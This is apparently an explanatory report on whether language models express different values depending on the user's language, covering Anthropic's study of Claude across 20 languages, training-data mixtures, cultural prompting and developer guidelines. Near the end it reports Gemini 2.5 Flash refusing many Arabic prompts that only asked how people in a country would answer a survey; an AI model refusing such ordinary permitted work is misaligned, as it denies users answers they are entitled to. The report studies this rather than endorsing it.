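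Politeness could have the opposite effect. Formal Hindi is more deferential than casual English, and a model that writes respectfully may also give more respectful advice about parents. Jeripity Venkata argues that politeness can't be the main explanation, because naming the country in an English question already changes the advice a great deal. That is a good argument about the effect of naming a country, but politeness could still explain why Claude's advice shifts further in the local language, since the style changes along with the language.

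A third factor is how much of its processing a model does in the user's language. Piper saw in the chat window that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about a question in English and then answered in another language. A model that decides on its advice in English and then translates it should give similar advice in every language. Researchers who study factual questions disagree about whether something similar happens inside models that don't write out their reasoning. According to Labat and colleagues, some have found a representation of facts shared across languages, which later parts of the model put into a particular language, while others have found that models memorise facts separately for each language.

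These influences can all affect the same model, and their balance could easily differ between companies. DeepSeek's advice on protests suggests that a developer's choices, or the laws it works under, can matter too. But the effects in the audit are so small that a longer list of dilemmas might show there is no difference in direction to explain.

### Three hundred thousand conversations

The largest study of language and values in ordinary use is Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It analysed 309,815 anonymised conversations from Claude's website and app in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer or a quarrel with a friend. The conversations were split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most with Claude, with roughly 5,000 for each pairing of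 model and language.

The analysis had four steps:

1. The researchers started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's replies and grouped those with similar meanings, which left 339.
2. For every conversation, an automated tool marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.
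3. A statistical procedure looked for values that tend to appear together and combined them into a few axes, much as the cultural map turns ten survey items into two.
4. They averaged the positions of the conversations in each language, after controlling for task, topic and the user's own values.

The controls are essential. If people who write in Hindi asked for comfort more often than people who write in Russian, Claude would be warmer on average in Hindi even if the language had no effect on how it answered a given request.

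| Axis | One end | The other end | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | going along with what the user wants | guarding against risk and harm | Arabic / English |
| Warmth and rigor | encouragement and positive framing | accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth and brevity | nuance and detailed explanation | doing only what the user asked | English / Arabic |
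| Candor and execution | openness about doubts and errors | a polished, results-oriented answer | Dutch / Indonesian |

Languages differed most on the warmth–rigor and candor–execution axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. English and Arabic were on opposite sides of all four axes.

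Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian. They might form different impressions of how good the plan is.

The four axes account for only 15% of the variation between conversations. (The cultural map's two axes account for 39%, but they summarise only ten survey items, compared with 339 values here.) Models also overlap a great deal along each axis, even where their averages differ. Opus 4.7 was on average 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 toward deference, one of the largest differences between models. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. A user would have trouble noticing this difference in a single reply, though it could add up over many.

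The labelling is a possible source of error. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so the model was labelling its own replies and those of closely related models. It might also detect warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out remaining bias, according to The Decoder.

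The controls cover the task, the topic and the user's values, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also respond to signs of a user's age, profession or region. If Claude's Hindi-speaking users are younger than its Russian-speaking ones, for example, some of the extra warmth in Hindi could be a response to age. Jeripity Venkata's experiment avoids this problem by sending the same dilemmas in each language, but it uses only ten dilemmas. The two studies' results for Claude are compatible, since both found it more accommodating in several languages other than English.

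### Tone and judgment

A reply can be warmer without expressing different values in the sense that a survey measures. If a business plan's costs are too high, "The costs are too high" and "You've made a wonderful start, and the next thing to fix is the costs" express the same judgment in different tones, while "This is a strong plan" expresses a different judgment. Claude's behaviour in Hindi seems to include changes in both tone and judgment, because humour and polite language belong to tone, while affirming someone's work can amount to rating it more highly.

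Most of Anthropic's axes, such as encouragement versus precision, have no equivalent in the World Values Survey. The study is therefore good evidence that Claude is inconsistent between languages, but it can't show whether Claude is closer to Indian opinion in Hindi. Claude could be warmest in Hindi and still give the same advice on an arranged marriage as in English.

Piper's examples show that a model's tone and its recommendations can change independently between languages. ChatGPT's wording to the parent of the gay son differed between languages, but its recommendation stayed the same. DeepSeek was friendly about the protest in both English and Chinese, but it tried to talk the user out of going only in Chinese. A study that scored only recommendations would have missed the difference in ChatGPT's replies, and one that scored only warmth would have mostly missed the difference in DeepSeek's.

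Jeripity Venkata's five-point scale doesn't distinguish a change in the recommended decision from a change in the advice about how to carry it out. Suppose Claude tells a user in English, "Turn down the marriage," and in Hindi, "Turn down the marriage, but speak to your parents with respect and thank them for their care." A judge could reasonably score the Hindi reply as more collectivist, although both replies recommend the same decision. A shift of 0.144 points is small enough to come entirely from additions like this.

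Researchers could separate judgment from politeness by recording what each reply recommends (accept the marriage, refuse it, or wait) before scoring how it is phrased. They could also translate all the replies into one language and have people score them without knowing which language each came from. Translation would remove some of the politeness, which would help in measuring judgment.

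## Does the English share of the training text cause the Western lean?

The English share of the training text probably explains part of the Western lean, but nobody seems to have tested this directly, and models trained only on Arabic also show Western defaults. The usual explanation is that models learn mostly from English text and so pick up the values of English speakers. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls skewed training data a major reason for models' narrow cultural viewpoint.

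### How the mixture could shape an answer

A model that predicts text well should continue a Hindi sentence about divorce the way Hindi writers would. If it had separate parameters for each language, adding English text would not affect its Hindi answers. But languages share many of a model's parameters, which also makes positive transfer possible. If the model learns from English text to treat divorce as an ordinary event, its predictions in Hindi can change too. Its Hindi answer would then blend the opinions in Hindi text with those in the whole mixture.

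Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 80% of English text on some question endorses a view, compared with 30% of text in language B, and that the mixture contains only these two languages. When someone asks in B, the answer draws 30% on B's own text and 70% on the pooled mixture. If the mixture is 90% English:

1. The share of the pooled text that endorses the view is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.
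2. The answer in B endorses it 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 61.5% of the time.

With equal amounts of each language, the pooled share falls to 55% and the answer in B falls to 47.5%. When answering in B, the model now usually rejects a view it used to endorse, although the opinions in B's text have not changed.

The table adds two more mixtures, and the answers in English if English also draws 30% on its own text.

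| English share of the mixture | Endorsement when asked in B | Endorsement when asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 33.5% | 48.5% |
| 0% | 30% | not applicable |

The two languages are 15 points apart whatever the mixture. In this toy case, the mixture determines how far the answers lean, and the weight on each language's own text determines how much they vary with the query language. The general formula is

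answer in B = b + (1 − w) × s × (e − b)

where b and e are the shares of B's text and English text that endorse the view, s is the English share of the mixture, and w is the weight on B's own text. If w is 1, the mixture has no effect. If w is 0, the model gives the same answer in both languages.

Real models don't average opinions like this, and w would probably rise as a language got more text. Still, the formula shows that the explanation works only if languages share enough inside the model for opinions in the English text to affect answers in B, and if the text in B contains different opinions.

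### English inside the model

Researchers can look for this sharing in a model's internal states. A model processes text in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. A method called the logit lens converts the numbers from a middle layer into a word, as if processing had stopped there.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the method on sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry a lot of meaning, the middle layers produced something close to English, which later layers turned into the language of the sentence. They also tried activation steering, which adds numbers to a model's internal states to push its output in some direction. Steering worked better when they calculated the numbers from English text than from text in the language the model was using.

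Language models may rely on English internally because it dominates their training text. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) describes earlier findings that Llama 2, trained mainly on English, tends to use English internally, whereas the LLM-jp models, trained on both Japanese and English, lean toward Japanese. The two sets of models differ in more than their training languages, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that those languages explain the difference. *LinguaMap* (2026) reviews several such studies and concludes that even models with diverse training text often use English as their default internal representation.

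A model can represent words in other languages much as it represents English words without reproducing English speakers' opinions. For example, it could represent the Hindi word for divorce almost exactly as it represents the English word and still predict that Hindi writers will disapprove of divorce.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested opinions more directly by giving 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' verdicts differed considerably between languages. Their reasoning differed less, at least in Qwen3.5-27B, the only model whose explanations the researchers analysed in detail. Its explanations focused mainly on consequences in five of the languages, and gave more weight to duty only in Hindi. This is roughly what we'd expect if the model used one way of reasoning about morality in every language,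 with small adjustments for each.

Farid and colleagues also searched the public training text of another model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that appeared word for word in its answers. About 89% of the web pages that matched Chinese answers were in Chinese, and about 85% of those that matched Spanish answers were in Spanish. But the search would miss most of the influence of English on Chinese answers, because a Chinese phrase can't match an English page word for word. The percentages are therefore only weak evidence that answers in each language draw mainly on text in that language. Only about 3% of the text in the English answers matched anything, and the researchers warn that a match doesn't show that a page caused an answer.

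### Adding one language under controlled conditions

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on models' internal states. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models on either English alone or English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. Every model had 310 million parameters, the same tokenizer and the same training recipe. They tested whether the second language changed how a model represents *English* concepts, such as whether it places "wedding dress" nearer to "white" or "red".

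They compared an English-only model with a bilingual one in four steps:

1. Rotate one model's internal coordinates to fit the other's as closely as possible, using 3,000 common English words. (Separately trained models use arbitrary coordinates, so the raw numbers can't be compared.)
2. Take 1,000 other English concepts and measure where each falls on 50 contrasts, such as red–white, sacred–secular and individualism–collectivism.
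3. Average the differences between the two models' positions.
4. Subtract the average difference between English-only models that differ only in their random seed.

A result above zero means that the second language made more difference than chance. The table gives the median over the eight languages.

| What the two models have in common | English-only model | Bilingual model | Extra difference, same English documents | Extra difference, separate English documents |
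|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 50 million tokens | 50 million English, 50 million other | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 100 million tokens | 50 million English, 50 million other | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Mukherjee and colleagues needed both comparisons because adding a second language either makes training longer or leaves less room for English. The extra difference is smaller when the amount of English is the same, so part of the larger figure probably comes from having less English. But some of it remains in both comparisons, so neither less English nor longer training can explain all of it.

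This supports one part of the mechanism, since text in one language changed associations in another. The same concept could move toward opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. But the researchers did not check whether these shifts matched the views of that language's speakers, such as whether Persian text moved English concepts toward where Iranians would place them. They trained only one model for each bilingual condition, gave every bilingual model equal amounts of the two languages, and did not test whether the models' answers changed.

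### Comparing finished models

The other evidence for the claim comes from comparing existing models trained on different language mixtures. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) asked four models 30 questions from the World Values Survey. They told each model to answer as a particular survey respondent, described by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They used 303 descriptions from Egypt and 303 from the United States, matched on every trait except region.

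The scores below measure how close the models came to the real respondents' answers, with partial credit for near misses. They are averages over Arabic and English prompts and leave out questions that a matching Egyptian and American answered the same way.

| Model | Training text | Match with Egyptians | Match with Americans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | mainly English | 48.6% | 64.9% | 16.3 |
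| Llama-2-Chat | mainly English | 46.3% | 63.1% | 16.8 |
| mT0-XXL | many languages, more balanced | 45.9% | 55.5% | 9.6 |
| AceGPT-Chat | Llama 2, then Arabic and English | 47.8% | 52.8% | 5.0 |

The two models with less English in their training have the smaller gaps, but mostly because they matched Americans less well, which weakens the support for the claim. Compared with Llama-2-Chat, AceGPT was 1.5 points closer to Egyptians and 10.3 points further from Americans. mT0 was no closer to Egyptians and 7.6 points further from Americans. A model that was simply worse at playing a survey respondent could produce a similar pattern.

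The claim has more support on a score that counts only exact matches. On that score, AceGPT matched Egyptians 29.7% of the time and mT0 27.9%, compared with 24.5% for Llama-2-Chat.

mT0 is a version of mT5 with further training on instructions, so English made up less than 6% of its pretraining text. It still matched Americans better than Egyptians. It also differs from Llama 2 in its design, its tokenizer, its web text and its later training, and any of these could have affected the scores.

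AceGPT and Llama-2-Chat are a better pair because AceGPT's developers started from Llama 2. However, they also trained it on instructions written to suit Arabic speakers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more Arabic text from the effect of different post-training. AlKhamissi and colleagues wanted to include an Arabic-only model, but the available ones couldn't follow instructions well enough to take the survey.

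Asking in Arabic brought GPT-3.5 and AceGPT about 3 points closer to Egyptians but moved Llama-2-Chat about 3 points further away. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute Llama-2-Chat's shift to the lack of Arabic in Llama 2's training, which they say left it with little knowledge of Egyptian culture. The model may also simply have understood the Arabic questions less well.

*Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (Kim and Baek, 2024) compared more models, using 209 survey questions and data from 55 countries. Most of the models matched Western countries best. Yi, a Chinese model trained on a lot of both English and Chinese text, matched non-Western countries noticeably better than the others did. The base version of Llama 3 matched Asian countries better than the base version of Llama 2 did.

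Every prompt named the country, so the study tested models' knowledge of its people's views rather than the values the models express by default. More training text of any kind could improve that knowledge, and Llama 3 was trained on far more text than Llama 2, including about thirty times as much in languages other than English. Kim and Baek found that phi-3, a small model whose training included text written by other models, did better than the larger Llama-3-8B, so the kind of text may matter as much as its language.

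The Yi result is still interesting because the model was prompted in English. If the Chinese text caused it, what the model learned from that text carried over to English, much as the second language did in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment.

The strongest claim comes from Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*. They gave 200 dilemmas, scenarios and unfinished sentences to GPT-4 and a Chinese model, then scored the answers on two of Hofstede's cultural dimensions.

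| Model | Individualism | Acceptance of hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.21 | −1.05 |
| ERNIE Bot | −0.89 | 0.76 |

The researchers conclude that models are "statistical mirrors" of the cultures in their training text. I give this result little weight. The paper's abstract calls the Chinese model ERNIE Bot, but its methods section mentions ERNIE Bot only as an example of the kind of model used, alongside one from Alibaba. The researchers also asked each question only once, although the replies involved some randomness. Even a perfect comparison of these two models couldn't isolate the effect of the training text, because different companies built them, under different laws and with different post-training.

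A comparison of two models can also mislead by chance. When Haslett and colleagues compared ten Chinese models with ten American ones, the two groups hardly differed.

### Western defaults without English

If English text were the only source of the lean, a model trained without English shouldn't have one. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models on Arabic sentences with a gap for a food, a drink, a person's name or something similar. They took the sentences from social media and chose some for their clearly Arab context. In one example, a model suggested an alcoholic drink after a mention of Islamic prayer.

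For each sentence, the study compared every Arab candidate for the gap with every Western one and counted how often the model gave the Western candidate a higher probability. In a sentence with an Arab context, a good model should almost never prefer the Western candidate. Most of the models preferred it in 40% to 60% of pairs, including models trained only on Arabic.

To find out why, Naous and colleagues built simple word-counting models from six collections of Arabic text and gave them the same test. Arabic Wikipedia produced the strongest Western preference, followed by international news and web pages. Local news and tweets produced the weakest. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and the researchers suggest that machine translation from languages such as English adds Western material to the web pages.

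The English share misses English opinions that arrive through translation, because developers count text translated into Arabic as Arabic. In the toy case, suppose a third of B's text is translated from English and keeps the English opinions. The share of B's text that endorses the view rises from 30% to 46.7%, so a model trained on B alone would already be more than halfway from 30% to the midpoint between the two languages. A 50/50 mixture would give 58.3% endorsement in B instead of 47.5%. Cutting the English share wouldn't remove the opinions in the translated text.

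These results don't rule out an effect of the mixture. Most of the multilingual models preferred Western candidates more strongly than the Arabic-only models did, as we would expect if English text contributed to the lean. A preference for Western dishes also isn't direct evidence about values, since a model could suggest lasagne for a family dinner in Cairo and still give a typically Egyptian answer about divorce.

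The way models process Arabic may also explain part of the preference. Many Arabic names are also ordinary words (Karim, for example, means "generous"). *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models struggle with words that have several meanings, and with Arabic words that resemble words in other languages written in the Arabic script. The tokenizer contributes to this problem, and a larger Arabic vocabulary made it worse. The performance gap between Arab and Western items was smaller when the models were tested in English. If English training text were the whole explanation, testing in English should hardly have narrowed the gap.

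Naous and colleagues wrote only that Western content in Arabic text "may be a key contributor". Plum and colleagues later described the work's results more strongly, as "said to be directly traceable to the training data".

### Models that fail to match their own languages

The mechanism also requires models to learn speakers' values from text in their language. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) tested multilingual BERT, XLM and XLM-R in 13 languages and found no statistically significant match between their answers and national surveys. Multilingual BERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, yet the correlation between their scores on religious values was only 0.09. If the text determined the values, two models trained on much the same text should agree more closely.

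This is weak evidence against the claim. With 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The study also doesn't measure whether the models leaned Western. But its result counts against the assumption that adding more Urdu text will bring a model's Urdu answers closer to Pakistani values.

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) compares multilingual models with single-language ones. If each language's text is responsible for the differences between languages, those differences should match across the two kinds of model, but they did so only sometimes.

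Nguyen and Ahmad argue from their results against the training-text explanation. If the composition of the text caused the lean, they reason, models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers should be closer to those populations. Yet their Qwen2.5 models leaned toward self-expression like the other models. AceGPT had no answer on national pride, so they filled in a neutral value, only as an illustration. The model then landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Middle Eastern or North African country was nearby.

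The argument is weaker than it looks. AceGPT started out as the mainly English Llama 2, so it isn't a model with an Arabic mixture, and outsiders don't know how much of Qwen's text is Chinese. All the questions were also in English. In the toy case, a model trained on equal amounts of English and B still endorses the English view 62.5% of the time when asked in English, so a Chinese model could lean Western in English even if the mechanism is right. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that the models might answer differently in Chinese or Arabic. (Haslett and colleagues did ask in Chinese, and the models still resembled Americans more.)

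### Other causes that would look the same

The most obvious alternative explanation is post-training, which is often mostly in English. If most of the people who rate a model's answers are American, or if a company's written guidelines reflect the views of its staff, the model could come to lean Western however much Hindi its pretraining text contained.

Kim and Baek compared base models with the chat models made from them, and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi matched people's survey answers much better. So post-training can greatly change how a model answers surveys, though part of this improvement may come from chat models simply being better at answering multiple-choice questions. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether post-training moves a model toward the West in particular, because the prompts asked about named countries.

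Post-training can also hide what a model learned earlier. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which uses the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, argues that safety training suppresses models' cultural knowledge. If so, a model might have learned typically Egyptian opinions from Arabic text but stopped giving them after safety training, and adding more Arabic to pretraining wouldn't help much.

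Post-training can't explain everything, however. The Arabic-only models that preferred Western dishes included ordinary gap-filling models with no assistant training.

Another possible explanation is that people who write online differ from their neighbours in similar ways everywhere. Arora and colleagues point out that a small and unrepresentative group of editors writes each Wikipedia, and that web text overrepresents people with internet access. If people who write a lot online are also better educated and less religious than average, training text that included every language in proportion to its speakers would still lean toward the views of educated, secular people. This would fit the finding that, within each European country, models are closer to educated and less religious people. The result would look like a Western lean even if no opinions had transferred between languages.

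Governments also write and remove text. Chinese web text includes a lot of state media, and censors have deleted much of the other material. A larger Chinese share might therefore bring a model closer to official opinion, which may differ from what Chinese people tell survey interviewers.

Developers also choose which text to use within each language. Many treat Wikipedia as a high-quality source and give it extra weight, although it was the most Western of the Arabic collections that Naous and colleagues tested. Replacing some of the Arabic Wikipedia text with local news and tweets might make a model less Western without changing the Arabic share.

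What the training text is about may matter as much as its language. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had OLMo-7B write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more memorised, culture-specific items for cultures that appear often in its training text, and none for some that appear rarely. It also favoured very common items regardless of which culture the prompt named. These results concern knowledge of food and clothing, but they suggest that a developer could improve a model's coverage of Kenya by adding more English text about Kenya, without changing the language mixture.

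Even a company with full access to its own training text may not know which of these causes matter. Anthropic found that Claude is warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in Russian, but says it doesn't yet know which properties of the training data drive such differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant text, or that some languages may have more professional writing in their training text.

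If the suggestion about abundant text is right, language proportions affect values differently than in the toy case. Claude's answers might differ in Hindi because post-training in mostly other languages had less effect on them, rather than because Hindi text contains different opinions. More Hindi text would then make Claude's Hindi answers *more* like its English ones.

### The missing experiment

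No published experiment appears to have varied only the language shares and then measured the values a model expresses. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with English shares from 0% to 80%, but they tested loss and benchmark scores rather than values. If those models still exist, someone could ask them value questions without the expense of training new ones.

Small versions of the experiment are feasible. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) describes matched training conditions that include 100 million words of English, 50 million words of English, and 50 million words each of English and a second language. The second condition lets researchers separate the effect of having less English from the effect of adding another language. Models this small may not be able to answer a survey, but researchers could compare the probabilities the models give to "important" and "unimportant"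 in a sentence about religion, as Arora and colleagues did.

A fuller experiment could go like this:

1. Train models of a few billion parameters with English shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, keeping the design, tokenizer and sources within each language the same.
2. Run two series, as Foroutan and colleagues did, one with a fixed total amount of text and one with a fixed amount of text in other languages. An effect that appears in both is hard to blame on having less text in those languages or on longer training.
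3. Repeat each run with at least three random seeds.
4. Put value questions to the base models, in English and in several languages that are each spoken mainly in one country.
5. Give every model identical post-training and ask again.

That makes 30 models. The repeats are needed because chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect. If the answers of otherwise identical models varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single models would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the 14-point effect in the toy case would be only twice that. With three models at each share, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 4 points.

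If the proposed mechanism is right, answers in every language should become less Western as the English share falls, in both series. If this happens only in the series with a fixed total, the cause is probably the amount of text in the other languages. If the base models differ but become alike after identical post-training, changing the mixture would have little effect on the chatbots people use. Researchers could also train two models without any English text, one with translated pages and one without them. If only the model trained with translations leaned Western, the English influence would be coming from text that developers count as another language.

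## Should a model's values follow the user's language, and what can move them?

Developers have not settled which values a model should express in each language, and they would still have to decide this even if researchers knew exactly how its language mixture shapes its values. Their methods for changing those values are also imprecise. Naming a country in the prompt often brings a model's answers closer to that country's opinions, but mostly when those opinions are far from the model's default. Further training on survey answers has moved models closer to the views of some groups and further from those of others.

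### Adapt, stay the same, or change only the tone

One view is that a model should adapt to the norms of the people it serves. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI argues that AI has to be locally relevant, which includes reflecting a country's cultural norms and values. Tao and colleagues' reason is that a model that leans toward self-expression values may make people's emails and posts sound more trusting, or more supportive of gender equality, than the writers are, which could misrepresent them to the people they work with.

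Another view is that a model should give the same answer to the same question in every language. If it is wrong for a man to hit his wife, it is wrong in Hindi and in English, and a bilingual user who got opposite answers would have reason to distrust both. Developers seldom state this as a rule for all values. OpenAI applies it to facts and to a list of "red lines" that hold in every country. But at present, a single answer would mostly resemble the opinions of people in rich Western countries.

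A third view is that the model could avoid the choice by presenting a range of opinions, or by changing its tone between languages but not its judgment. In an earlier update to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI encouraged answering culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. Its localization policy for ChatGPT allows changes to "language or tone" but not to the substance or balance of facts.

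Researchers at Peking University propose that cultures should negotiate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained a model on survey answers from each of eight countries, including Iraq, Thailand and the United States. Pairs of these models then proposed guidelines on contested questions, and each proposal got a score:

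utility = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency measures how similar the proposal is to that country's starting position, acceptance measures how similar it is to the other side's current proposals, and novelty penalizes repetition. The negotiation stops when neither side can improve its score. Ordinary debates between the Thai and American models drifted toward the American position, while negotiation produced more balanced outcomes. The models still kept only about 56% of their original value orientations on average, and no one in Thailand or Iraq had agreed to the results.

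### Four hard cases

Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries. In Mexico, 60% of people consider abortion morally unacceptable, compared with 27% in Spain, so a model that adapted to "Spanish speakers" would have to choose a country or give an average that suits neither. Tao and colleagues point out that many people have to write in English at work but would rather convey their own values than American ones. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ask whether speaking a language implies anything about a user's values. This is a strong objection to adapting to the language, but a weaker one to adapting to a user who says where they live and what they want.

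The next case is a user who disagrees with most people in her country. About one Ethiopian respondent in eight did not choose "never justifiable" on abortion. A model that adapts to Ethiopia gives a woman in that minority the majority's answer, and she may have turned to a chatbot because she couldn't ask her neighbours. Giving everyone the same answer doesn't solve the problem, because today's defaults might suit her but fail a religious conservative in Denmark. Presenting a range of views treats both of them better, at least when they aren't asking what they should do.

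In some surveys, most respondents favour restricting other people's rights. Suppose most people in a country object to gay neighbours, and a landlord there wants help writing an advertisement that excludes gay tenants. A model that simply adopted the majority's values would write it. OpenAI's red lines appear to forbid this everywhere, because they rule out persecution and "targeted or scaled exclusion". They don't settle what the model should tell a father in the same country who asks whether to disown his gay son. In both conversations, the model can report what most people there think without endorsing it.

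A model with the same values everywhere would still have to adapt its advice to local conditions. If a gay man asks whether to come out to his employer, good advice depends on whether homosexuality is a crime where he lives. A model could give the same weight to his safety and freedom in either case and still recommend different things. Researchers who compare only the recommendations would count this as a difference in values.

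The last case is Anthropic's example of a business plan that Claude might judge warmly in Hindi and strictly in Russian. Whether the plan's costs are too high doesn't depend on the language, so the judgment should be the same. Changing only the tone may not achieve this, because people infer judgments from tone. If Hindi speakers expect criticism to be softened with praise, they may take a mild remark to mean that the plan is poor, while Russian readers might take a word-for-word translation of it as approval. A better test than comparing translations would be to ask readers in each language what grade they think the plan received.

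### What developers' guidelines settle

OpenAI's promise not to change "the substance or balance of facts" doesn't cover most value questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable, because they aren't questions of fact. The promise does limit the changes governments can obtain without users knowing. If ChatGPT leaves something out because a local law requires it, OpenAI says the reply will indicate what kind of information is missing and why.

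OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also added a default on following relevant social norms. This raises the question of which norms are relevant to the Ethiopian dissenter. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't help with difficult cases.

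Anthropic says it isn't sure how much of the variation between languages is desirable. Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, names warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary by language. Some of the variation may fit local conversational norms, but some may mean that Claude matches its intended behaviour less closely in certain languages and so serves their speakers less well.

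Anthropic thinks that deciding whether a model's values should follow the user's language would require weighing the views of the people who speak each language. It suggests asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude or the quality of Claude's decisions, then checking how their answers relate to the values Claude expresses. This would be more useful than guessing, but if Anthropic then followed the average Hindi speaker's preference, Hindi speakers who disagree would still have that preference applied to them.

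### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting is the easiest way to change a model's answers. Tao and colleagues tested it on five OpenAI models for 107 countries and territories. The distances below are in units of the cultural map.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries and territories that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
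| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that improved is a poor measure of how much they improved. More countries improved with GPT-3 than with GPT-4o, but the average distance fell by only 12% for GPT-3, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining average distance, 1.57 units, is about the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

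For the other 19% to 29% of countries, depending on the model, naming the country didn't improve the match or made it worse. With GPT-4o, the countries whose match worsened most included Finland, Luxembourg and Switzerland, all of which its default answers already matched closely. Switzerland's distance rose from 0.45 to 2.48. These matches had little room to improve, and the model seems to have exaggerated what makes each country distinctive. A close starting match can't be the whole explanation, though, because Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

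Cultural prompting has the advantage of leaving the choice to the user. The Ethiopian dissenter can leave out her country or describe her own views instead. But it helps only people who know that the model has a default and that they can change it.

### Does it matter how the prompt mentions the country?

Wedgwood and colleagues compared several ways of hinting at a user's culture. They gave four recent models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, which they paired with 13 countries (Arabic, for example, with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco). For Egypt, each model got the question in Arabic on its own, and then with the Arabic for each of these additions:

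- "I am from Egypt."
- "Answer as if you are from Egypt."
- "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

They scored each prompt by how much closer it brought the model to the survey:

improvement = distance of the model's plain English answer from the survey − distance of its new answer from the survey

Distances run from 0 to 1, so an improvement of 0.05 means the gap shrank by a twentieth of the scale. A negative improvement means the gap grew.

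| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the models' answers by more than 0.1 on average, but three of the four models ended up slightly further from the survey. The "I am from…" prompt, which is the closest to a user mentioning where they live in an ordinary conversation, also had small effects.

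Asking for a prediction of Egyptians' answers worked best for three of the models. However, a prediction tests only what a model knows about Egyptians, and the model's advice to an Egyptian user may stay the same. Much of the change also didn't bring the answers closer to the survey. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its plain English answers by an average of 0.261 but were only 0.073 closer to the survey.

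The 21,008 replies amount to one for each combination of question, model, prompt and country, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The score measures improvement rather than final closeness to the survey. Gemini improved most, partly because it started furthest away, but GPT-5.4's predictions ended up closer (0.270 compared with 0.291). Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, largely because it refused many of the Arabic ones.

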